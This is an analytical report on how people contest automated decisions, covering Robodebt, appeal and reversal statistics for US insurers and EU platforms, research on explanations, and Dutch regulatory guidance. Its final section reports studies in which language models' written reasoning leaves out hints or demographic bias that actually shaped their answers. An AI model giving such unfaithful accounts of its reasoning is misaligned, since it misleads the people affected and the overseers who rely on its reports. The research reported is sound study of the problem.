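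The lack of precedent explains much of what happened in Robodebt. If Carney's ruling had bound the department, it would have had to stop averaging or appeal in 2017. But precedent is not enough on its own, because a binding ruling spreads a mistake as efficiently as a correction, and a mistake by the highest court is the hardest to undo. After the highest Dutch court accepted the all-or-nothing rule, courts applied the same wrong interpretation to each new appeal.

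Australia is also the clearest example of an agency avoiding a general ruling. An agency is normally right to settle a weak case rather than fight for A$3,000 it isn't owed, but it should not then make the same claim against thousands of other people, as Australia's did. The recommendation of May 2018 shows that at least some officials understood what publicity would do to the scheme. The Dutch authority, by contrast, defended its rule in court and kept winning. Some settlements do help other victims. Michigan's covered past findings against people who had never sued, and Houston's changed the policy for the whole district. In Australia, individual settlements blocked a general solution because the agency could choose which cases would reach a judgment.

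Somebody had to connect the individual cases. Lawyers did this in Michigan, Idaho and Houston, and journalists and politicians did much of it in the Netherlands. Amato, too, was an individual challenging her own debt, so contestation did not fail in Australia. But her publicly funded legal team wanted a general ruling and had already seen the government erase one client's debt. Most people with a debt that size could not have paid for such a case and would have had little reason to continue once the debt had fallen to A$1.48.

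The tribunal rulings revealed the systemic error. By March 2017 the department had a reasoned decision explaining why averaging was unlawful, and its own lawyers could find no fault with the reasoning. Government lawyers had raised the same problem in 2014, before the scheme began. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* lists the way agencies dealt with tribunal cases as one reason Robodebt was able to continue. Better explanations or more appeals would not have helped much if the department had kept ignoring the results.

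Australia has since created a new tribunal, which must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou believes that under these rules the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017, though he accepts that the department could still have avoided a ruling by the tribunal's senior panel. Carney (2025) is more doubtful, arguing in *Carney Public Lecture 2025* that the reforms have improved remedies for individual grievances but do not adequately deal with mass ones. Carney's view is more persuasive as long as an agency can end a test case by paying one person, but the new tribunal has not yet faced anything on the scale of Robodebt.

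### The cases that never became scandals

All these programmes are well documented because they went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often appeals fail. If an agency introduced a faulty formula in January, lost ten appeals in February and corrected the formula in March, there would be no Royal Commission, no class action and probably no newspaper article. Appeals might regularly lead to early corrections like this, but a collection of scandals would not include them.

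Some failures also stay hidden. Outsiders learned how many tribunal rulings had gone against Robodebt only because a new government set up an inquiry with the power to demand documents. A smaller programme with the same defect, in a country that held no such inquiry, might still be running. These cases therefore show that hundreds of successful appeals can fail to stop a bad system, but not whether appeals usually stop one. A fair estimate would need a sample of automated programmes chosen without regard to how they turned out, with records of every appeal and of what the agency changed afterwards.

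## How many people contest, and how many win

US health insurers and large online platforms in the EU must report regularly on appeals, so their figures avoid the bias of looking only at scandals. The contest rate is the share of adverse decisions that people challenge, and the reversal rate is the share of those challenges that succeed. Multiplying the two gives the share of all adverse decisions that appeals overturn.

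### Refusals by American health insurers

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members get their cover from private insurers, through plans called Medicare Advantage. Nearly all members of these plans need the insurer's approval before some treatments, which is known as prior authorisation. In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million requests and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed decisions.

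That makes about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded. Appeals reversed about 9% of all refusals, and about 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

People who buy their own insurance on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appeal far less. Insurers there refused about 85 million claims for treatment within their networks in 2024, and customers appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, or 0.3%, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed refusals, although its totals (165,863 out of 262,982) come to 63%. By either figure, appeals reversed about one in a thousand of all refusals.

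The two contest rates measure different things. A patient refused prior authorisation may be waiting for an operation that their doctor wants to go ahead. The marketplace figures cover bills that arrive after treatment, and about a quarter of the reasons for refusal were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. Only 5% concerned medical necessity. Nobody needs to appeal the refusal of a duplicate bill. A provider can also file a new claim, and if the insurer pays that one, the original still counts as refused. The 0.3% therefore understates how often refusals are put right.

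Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for only a few services, and its appeals succeed much less often.

| Type of decision | Refusals | Contest rate | Reversal rate | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
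| HealthCare.gov, in-network claims, 2024 | About 85 million | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

Insurers had to publish some prior authorisation figures for 2025 on their own websites, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collects those of the largest companies. The reversal rate was 67% in Medicare Advantage, 43% on the marketplace and 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so we can't calculate a contest rate from these figures.

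The apparent fall in the success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals, from 80.7% to 67%, may not be real. KFF weighted the 2025 rates by each insurer's membership, so a large insurer with few appeals can pull the average down. Members of Kaiser Permanente, one such insurer, appealed only 1.6% of refusals in 2024 and won 51% of those appeals, the lowest rates on both measures.

Outside review may explain some of the difference between the markets. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review their refusals closely when a patient first appeals, which would lead to more reversals. Centene's figures fit that explanation, since it reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare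 Advantage and 54% on the marketplace. But UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid, which has no automatic outside review.

Marketplace customers who lose an appeal can often ask for an external review, but they did so in only about 4% of cases. The federal government has collected figures on marketplace refusals since the 2015 plan year but, according to KFF, has not used them to oversee insurers.

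### Complaints about online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, gives users two ways to challenge a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account. Article 20 gives them at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. People can also challenge a platform's rejection of their report of illegal content, as the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains.

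In about two years, users challenged 165 million content moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reports that in the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta and won 35% of the time.

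These are huge numbers of reversals, but users must still have contested only a small share of decisions. Platforms send the reasons for their decisions to a public database, which holds billions of entries. If they had made ten billion decisions in those two years, users would have challenged less than 2% of them.

Agence Europe's *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge* reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. A reversal therefore usually means that a platform misapplied one of its own rules, which it can change.

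Very few users go on to an independent body. The same report counts just over 1,800 out-of-court disputes in those six months. If complaints to the platforms arrived at an even pace, the platforms rejected about 29 million every six months, or roughly 16,000 for every dispute that went to an independent body. The bodies were new, and hardly anyone knew about them when they opened in 2024, according to *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, a Tech Policy Press article written from inside one of them. Nine were active by 2026.

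Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) covers its first ten months, to August 2025, and records nearly 10,000 disputes and more than 1,500 decisions, over three quarters of them against the platform. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, which overlaps with the first report's period, and records more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, and 10,285 decisions. A decision took 65 days on average.

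The 2026 report gives a reversal rate of 59%, but the rate depends on which cases are counted. The 59% covers only the 2,907 cases in which the Centre saw the disputed content. In another 7,378 cases the platform never sent the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting these as wins raises the rate to 88%. In most of the cases where the Centre saw the content, the user wanted the platform to take down somebody else's post. In the roughly 720 cases where it reviewed a decision against the user's own post or account, it sided with the user about 49% of the time. For suspended accounts alone the rate was 35%, based on fewer than 150 cases.

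A default decision does little for the user. The Centre's decisions don't bind the platforms, and it still lacks consistent information on whether platforms follow them. More than 5,000 people had eligible disputes over suspended accounts, but in most of these cases the platform did not provide the post that led to the suspension. Some platforms replied that they couldn't find it, and others sent only the user's profile text. The procedure works much better when a platform cooperates. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude that followed Meta's rules on blurring. The Centre recommended restoring it for adult users, and Facebook had done so by March.

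The dispute bodies are difficult to compare because they opened at different times and report on different periods, as DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* points out. One body, User Rights, analysed 8,749 proceedings in its first report, according to Luma's event announcement *Article 21 of the DSA in Practice*.

### Who knows about the right and who uses it

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, published a survey about algorithms and people's rights. The research firm Invior had invited 10,000 members of its citizens' panel a year earlier, and 1,480 completed it. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* reports that 37% of these respondents didn't know they have a right to human intervention when software makes an important decision about them. The headline overstates this finding, since the other 63% said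 they did know. More people, 89%, knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data.

The share of respondents who really knew of the right to human intervention may be well below 63%. The questionnaire also listed an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% of respondents believed it existed. If people who have never heard of the real right also say yes 37% of the time, then only about 41% of respondents really knew of it (0.41 plus 37% of the remaining 0.59 makes 0.63). This correction is rough, because the invented right sounds a lot like Article 22 and some respondents may have had the real one in mind. On the other hand, the respondents were the 15% of an online panel willing to answer questions about algorithms, and they probably know more than most people.

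Many people also don't suspect that software was involved. When the survey described somebody who has waited years for social housing and never gets invited to a viewing, while others do, only 36% of respondents thought an algorithm was a likely cause. The AP took the scenario from a real case, in which software miscalculated a man's income and screened him out, and he learned that there was a decision to contest only through an access request.

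Of the respondents, 19% had received an adverse decision that the organisation couldn't explain. Among them, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the AP and 39% didn't complain at all. Respondents weren't asked whether software had made these decisions, although PPC Land calls them automated at one point. Of those who hadn't complained, 31% didn't know they could, 27% didn't know where or how, 20% thought the matter wasn't serious enough and 18% saw no point.

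The 44% contest rate and the insurers' much lower figures measure different things. People remember the decisions that upset them, and a complaint can be just an angry phone call, while insurers count only formal appeals, as a share of all the refusals they issue. In a 2023 KFF survey, one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

There is much less evidence on how income, education and health affect who appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers report only totals for each contract, which can't show whether richer or better educated patients appeal more. In KFF's survey, 58% of people with Medicare knew they had a right to an external appeal, compared with 45% of people with Medicaid and 34% of people with marketplace plans. Medicaid members have low incomes, so knowledge of this right doesn't simply rise with income. Illness could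 make patients more or less likely to appeal, because a very sick patient has more reason to appeal but less strength to do it.

PPC Land writes that Dutch people with low digital skills were more often wrong about their rights. But it also reports that 40% of the most skilled group didn't know about the right to human intervention, slightly more than the 37% overall. If both statements are right, digital skill doesn't help people much in knowing about this particular right.

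Organisations file many of the disputes about platforms. Courthouse News reports that groups such as digiQ in Slovakia and the Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium sent Appeals Centre Europe large batches of disputes about racist and antisemitic posts. Belgium and Slovakia are among the five countries with the most disputes per person. The ranking may therefore reflect where a few active organisations are based more than how Belgians or Slovaks feel about moderation.

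### What a reversal rate can show

Patients choose which refusals to appeal, and those with a strong case, a persistent doctor and a lot to lose are much more likely to appeal than those whose requests were hopeless from the start. So when insurers reverse 80% of the refusals that patients appeal, it does not mean that 80% of all refusals are wrong.

The table below shows two imaginary insurers that each refuse 1,000 requests. For simplicity, the reviewers in this example are always right, though real reviewers sometimes make mistakes.

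| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 120 | 800 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals (all succeed) | 93 | 93 |
| Appeals against correct refusals (all fail) | 22 | 22 |
| Contest rate | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Reversal rate | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody challenges | 27 | 707 |

Both insurers would report almost exactly the rates of Medicare Advantage in 2024. Insurer A makes a moderate number of mistakes, and appeals correct most of them. Four out of five of Insurer B's refusals are wrong, and appeals correct fewer than one in eight of those mistakes. If reviewers always decided appeals correctly, these rates would be consistent with a share of wrong refusals anywhere from 9.3%, if every wrong refusal was challenged, to 97.8%, if every unchallenged refusal was wrong.

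Checking a random sample of 50 unchallenged refusals from each insurer would quickly show the difference between the two. The checker would expect to find one or two mistakes at insurer A and about 40 at insurer B. The inspector general did a similar check for a 2022 study of Medicare Advantage, using a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals from one week in June 2019. The study found that 13% of such refusals met Medicare's coverage rules, which is a serious error rate for decisions about medical care but far below 80%.

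A successful appeal doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the information it had. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. But the patient still waited for treatment, so the reversal shows a failure somewhere in the process, possibly in how the insurer asks for evidence.

In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients and suppliers challenged 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs and won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they challenged 19.6% of refusals and won 26.3% of the appeals. Equipment appeals may have succeeded more often because only people with very strong cases bothered to file them. But hospital outpatient services had both a lower contest rate than ambulance transport (6.6%) and a lower reversal rate (22.2%), so the kind of service matters too.

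In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals contested rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the reversal rate stayed above 80%. This suggests that many of the unchallenged refusals were winnable, because if patients had already been appealing nearly all the winnable cases in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have dropped. However, insurers may also have changed what they refuse.

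The selection problem also affects an error rate alleged in a lawsuit over prediction software. In November 2023 the families of two Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it had used a tool called nH Predict to cut off post-hospital care too early. They put the tool's error rate at 90%, because about that share of appealed refusals was reversed, and alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth says that the tool doesn't decide coverage. If the plaintiffs' figures are right, the 90% is based on about two patients in every thousand, so it is very weak evidence of how often the tool was wrong about the rest.

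The low contest rate supports the patients' case better than the supposed error rate does, since an insurer can profit from wrong refusals when hardly anyone appeals. At Medicare Advantage's overall rates of appeal and reversal, an insurer that refused $100 million of treatment would have to pay for roughly $9 million of it after appeals, if the appealed treatments cost about as much as the rest. In February 2025 the judge let part of the lawsuit proceed and did not require the patients to complete Medicare's appeals process first.

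Reversal rates are more useful for finding weak spots within one system. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods, and with 48% under their rules on adult nudity. A platform could take this as a reason to examine its restricted goods rule first. But these rates don't measure how often removals under each rule are wrong, because one group had only 100 cases and the other 229, and users may select their cases differently in each.

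### From mixed decisions to fully automated ones

None of these figures describes purely automated decisions. Health insurers use software, including AI, to review requests, and KFF thinks this partly explains why the median response time is now about a day. But the figures insurers have to publish don't separate refusals by software from refusals by employees. The platforms' 165 million contested decisions also include both automated and human decisions.

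Combining automated decisions with those involving employees can hide large differences between them. In Michigan, fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong about twice as often as those in which an employee played some part. The combined error rate of 70% doesn't describe either group. An insurer's overall reversal rate could hide a similar gap, with automated decisions reversed either more or less often than the others.

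The contest rate for fully automated decisions is probably lower than in Medicare Advantage, where patients get notice of a refusal and a doctor can help them appeal. A job applicant rejected by software has no such help and may not know there was a decision to challenge. Contesting is also fairly easy for platform users, who can often complain in the same app where they learned of the removal. Contest rates of 11.5% or 2% are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate the rate for a lender's or an employer's software.

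The reversal rate is harder to apply to automated decisions. If software makes obvious mistakes, such as attributing another person's debt to a borrower, most challengers should win. If it relies on a complicated score, a challenger may be unable to show what is wrong with the score and may lose even when the decision was a mistake. A low reversal rate could then mean either that the system is accurate or that challengers cannot prove its mistakes.

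## What an explanation lets a person prove

An explanation is usually the only evidence a challenger gets, so it matters what an explanation can prove.

Most technical research on explanations has been about recourse, which means telling people how they can get a different decision next time, for instance by paying off a credit card before they apply again. Recourse leaves the original decision unchallenged, whereas contesting a decision means claiming that it was wrong. If a bank wrongly refuses someone and then gives them good advice on recourse, the applicant has to change their circumstances to get what the bank should have approved the first time.

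*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) analyses contestation formally. It concludes that the usual explanations can't establish that a particular decision was wrong, and describes three kinds of evidence that can.

### What makes a decision wrong

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if an applicant will repay and 0 if they won't. The "normatively correct" decision is to lend if y is 1. "Normative" refers only to the bank's own principle and doesn't mean the principle is fair.

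The bank can't know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it relies on features x, such as income and debts. A share p(x) of the people with the same features will repay. The bank chooses a threshold τ, and the "epistemically correct" decision is to lend if p(x) is above τ. This is the decision that the person's true features justify under the bank's own policy.

The bank doesn't know p(x) either. It bases its decision on a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of the person's features, x̃, which may contain errors.

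| Decision | Rule for lending | What can make it differ from the one above |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y = 1 | |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ | The features don't settle who will repay |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ | The model or the record is wrong |

A bank that refuses loans when the risk of default exceeds 30% has in effect set τ at 0.7. Suppose 100 applicants have the same features and 40 of them would default. The bank refuses all 100, which is epistemically correct. But the refusals of the 60 who would have repaid are normatively incorrect, and none of those applicants can prove it at the time.

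An applicant could also argue that a 30% limit is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside and hold the bank only to its own standards. This is a practical choice, because most disputes never reach a court and the applicant has to persuade the bank itself.

### Why the usual explanations prove so little

Three common methods explain a decision by changing the model's input and observing the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the person's data that would have reversed the decision. LIME makes many small changes and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula shows whether each feature raises or lowers the model's estimate for similar people. Anchors looks for a rule, such as "a loan of more than 31 months and little money in the account", under which nearly all similar cases get the same decision.

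People can compare the result with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit records. They trained a model and picked the refused applicant closest to approval. This person had asked for 1,344, and the model would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money improved the applicant's chances. That seems absurd, and the applicant might reasonably think it proves the refusal wrong.

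An explanation may show that the model refused an applicant's loan but would approve an almost identical application for a slightly larger one. If the two applications should get the same decision, one of the results is a mistake. But the mistake could be the approval of the larger loan, so the explanation doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

The paper demonstrates this with an artificial model. Each applicant's true chance of repayment is x, a number from 0 to 1, and the bank lends when the model's estimate of that chance is above 0.5. The estimate is 2x up to the midpoint and 2 − 2x after it, so it wrongly falls as x rises past 0.5. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while a very similar applicant at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. Neither was likely to repay, so the refusal was correct and the loan was the error.

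A person can prove even less with LIME. For an applicant at x = 0.6, the same model estimates a probability of 0.8, and LIME would correctly show that this estimate falls as x rises, when it should rise. The estimate is wrong, but the bank is right to lend to this applicant and to everyone with a similar x. An Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound reason for approval can show that some similar case gets the wrong decision, but again not which one.

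All of this depends on common sense, which is sometimes wrong. A lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old. A very high income can come from unstable self-employment, so more income doesn't always mean less risk.

The credit example is also more extreme than anything a competent lender should produce. The researchers deliberately used a model that had fitted its training data too closely. It classified only 68% of the test cases correctly, slightly worse than approving everyone, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks. A better model would give fewer absurd answers, but it would still make mistakes, and applicants would have less evidence to challenge them with.

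### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Marta and Jonas apply to a bank that refuses anyone whose predicted default risk exceeds 30%. The model gives each of them 38%, and the bank refuses both. (The applicants and all the figures are invented.)

Marta earns €42,000 a year, but the bank recorded €24,000. With the correct income, the model gives 22%. Her case is the easiest to win, because the bank can't reject her argument without doubting its own model.

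Marta needs to see the data the bank used about her and the model's result with her correct income. Her payslips can prove that the record was wrong, but not that the error changed the decision. If the corrected risk had been 33%, the refusal would have stood. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which would let people test the model on a limited number of inputs.

A counterfactual might have helped Marta, but only by luck. If the bank had told her it would have approved her with an income of €32,000, she would have noticed the mistake immediately. If it had told her it would have approved a smaller loan, she might have just borrowed less.

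The bank's data on Jonas are correct, but a second model, as accurate overall as the bank's, puts his risk at 24%. Training a model involves many choices with no single right answer, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people, which is known as predictive multiplicity.

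One favourable model is weak evidence, because someone could have tried hundreds of models to find it. Jonas needs to see how a random sample of models from the bank's selection process would have decided his case, and the bank has to draw that sample without looking at his data. Suppose it trains 100 such models and 35 of them would approve him. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 65 models are wrong about Jonas, and if refusal is correct, 35 are wrong. Either way, a model from this process has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about him.

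This lower bound is of limited use to Jonas because it describes the bank's process rather than the refusal he received. It also can never exceed 50%, because it is always the smaller of the two shares. If 90 of the 100 models would approve him, the bound drops to 10%, even though his case is much stronger because the bank's model now disagrees with most of the others. So Jonas should ask how many models would approve him and how many would refuse him. If 35 would approve him, he has a good argument for a careful human review but a weak one for getting the loan. The bank may also have a good reason to prefer its own model.

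Other applicants can win only with facts that were not among the model's inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. A student flagged by software for cheating could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A freelancer refused for irregular income could show a signed two-year contract. The model has no input for the contract, so nobody can rerun it to test the contract's effect. The freelancer has to explain why the contract lowers the risk enough to change the decision, and a person at the bank has to judge that argument. Such an argument is often as close as anyone can get to proving that a decision was normatively incorrect.

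The paper supports this with a theorem that, if predictions are as good as the evidence allows, more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof works if the bank lends whenever repayment is more likely than default, but it fails for some other thresholds. Take 100 applicants with a 25% default risk. A bank with a 30% limit approves them all and makes 25 wrong decisions. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with a 10% risk and 50 with a 40% risk. The bank approves the first 50, of whom 5 default, and refuses the others, of whom 30 would have repaid. It now makes 35 wrong decisions, although only 5 of its loans are bad instead of 25.

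This problem doesn't weaken a refused applicant's case. If new evidence really brings a person's risk below 30%, approving the loan is much more likely to be right than refusing it. In practice, though, people submit evidence in their own favour, so the reviewer also has to consider what they may have left out.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability narrowly. They consider only a layperson's challenge to an individual decision and, for simplicity, assume that software made the decision alone. But they require less proof than Freiesleben and colleagues, who ask what would justify changing the result. For Huang and Grote, a person needs information that can support a demand to revoke the decision. Because they count a review or a rerun as a form of revocation, the evidence only has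 to show a serious possibility of error.

A counterfactual can meet the lower standard, most clearly in cases of discrimination. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the AP describes how software refused a Finnish man a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

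The two papers would treat his case differently. For Freiesleben and colleagues, the refusal could be epistemically correct if men with his features did default more often, and they leave the ethical objection to other research. For Huang and Grote, he has grounds to contest the refusal if changing only an inadmissible feature reverses the result. Their view is more convincing here, since refusing someone because of their sex is objectionable even if the prediction is accurate.

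However, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals in practice, because many counterfactuals are true of the same decision and the organisation usually chooses which one to disclose. They discuss Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose case led to a lawsuit over personality tests in hiring. Behm needed to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. It might also have been true that a PhD would have helped, but knowing that would have been useless for challenging the decision.

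Checking every suspicious feature also takes a lot of work, because features have to be tested in combination. A model might reject a woman of colour and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. Five yes-or-no characteristics give 31 combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

The two papers largely agree about errors in the data. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because of an incorrect debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it happened to include that ratio, so they think the bank should simply let her check its records.

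Both papers also propose letting people query the model themselves. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries, because many queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. They suggest that case workers could help people choose their questions. Huang and Grote also assume that the organisation may want to hide its errors, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that both sides want the right decision and leave hostile settings for future work. Schufa's long resistance to explaining its scores fits Huang and Grote's assumption better.

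The two standards suit different stages of a challenge. A serious possibility of error should be enough to get a review, or people would have to prove their case before anyone looked at it. But the reviewer then needs a reason to change the result, such as evidence like Marta's.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

An explanation can make a process feel fairer without helping anyone spot a mistake. Yurrita and colleagues studied perceptions of fairness in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2023 experiment in which 267 people judged loan decisions. Explanations made participants feel more fairly treated in terms of information, and a chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. The study measured only perceptions, so it doesn't show whether participants who felt better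 informed could have caught a wrong decision.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes. Across a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some could see how it calculated its predictions, and others saw only the predictions. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting large errors, apparently because they had too much information.

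Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar problem in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies, with recommendations from an AI system. Explanations that highlighted influential words changed how fair the system seemed and how often participants followed its recommendations, but didn't help them tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

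These results are discouraging for anyone hoping that explanations alone will expose errors, but Marta's situation is different. None of the three experiments gave people their own records with a mistake in them. Marta can see that €24,000 isn't her income without understanding the model. The experiments are more relevant to Jonas, who would have to find a fault in the model itself.

### What the Dutch regulator expects

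Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the GDPR already gives people access to all three kinds of evidence. The argument is strongest for incorrect data, because people can request the data an organisation holds about them. The right to express one's point of view fits overruling evidence fairly well. What-if access goes further than the comparison with different data that the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The argument looks weakest for predictive multiplicity. Five months after the paper appeared, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that people can't use the GDPR to find out how scientifically sound a scoring model is.

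The AP's draft guidance of April 2026 would help Marta more than Jonas. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), an explanation requested after a decision has to include the personal data used as factors, their weight in that decision, and intermediate results such as scores, and has to explain how the data led to the outcome. Marta would see the €24,000. Jonas would learn which factors counted against him, but not that other models would have approved him.

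The draft sorts models by how easy they are to explain. Simple rules and formulas are the easiest. The AP's example predicts the price of a house in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, so anyone can check the calculation for their own house. Large decision trees and formulas with many variables fall in the middle and need extra techniques, such as counterfactuals, LIME or SHAP (another method for estimating how much each factor contributed). The AP cites a study which found that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough. Organisations may therefore have to add information.

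Opaque models are at the other end, and the AP thinks no adequate technique for explaining them exists yet. An organisation that wants to use an opaque model for automated decisions must work out beforehand whether it can meet its duty to explain. If the AP keeps and enforces this position, some models will be unsuitable for solely automated decisions, however accurate they are.

The draft also advises against wording such as "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" and recommends telling people plainly that the size of the requested loan had the most influence. It cites an Amsterdam judgment against vague words such as "may" and "possibly". As with trade secrets, an organisation that fears manipulation can limit an explanation for a concrete reason but can't refuse to explain.

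The consultation ran until 26 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation*, 2026). The AP planned to publish the final guidance later in the year, according to its workshop notice, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. Guidance doesn't bind the courts, but it shows what the AP is likely to ask for when somebody complains.

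### The reasons a language model gives

The same notice mentions the growing use of language models in workplace software. The draft guidance doesn't accept a language model's description of its own decision as an explanation. Unlike LIME, a language model can write this description in fluent sentences, which an employer might be tempted to send to a rejected applicant. PPC Land reports that if a model answers that the square root of 9 is 3 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer without describing how the system produced it.

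Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons match what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would mention it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily accurate.

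A hiring experiment comes closer to a decision that somebody might contest. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also from 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave several language models CVs that differed in the candidate's apparent race or sex. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this. A rejected white man would have read plausible comments about his experience and had no reason to suspect that his race or sex had played a part. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) reports that the use of AI in recruitment is growing strongly among both employers and applicants.

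Other tests found fewer problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, from 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is larger than another and then the opposite. Some models gave the same answer to both and justified it each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same version of Claude did badly on the hints, which suggests that the result depends heavily on what researchers test.

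Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are probably out of date. But even if a model's stated reasons were accurate 95% of the time, a rejected applicant couldn't tell whether theirs were among the inaccurate 5%. The Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and a plausible explanation written by the model doesn't establish what those were.

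Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* suggests Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, and LIME for models too complex to trace, but the AP considers the results of these techniques incomplete. Rerunning the model would be more informative. An employer could submit the same CV 100 times under a man's name and 100 times under a woman's and compare the results. The test needs many runs because a language model can give different answers to the same input. It could expose discrimination that the written reasons leave out, but it would not fully explain one applicant's rejection.

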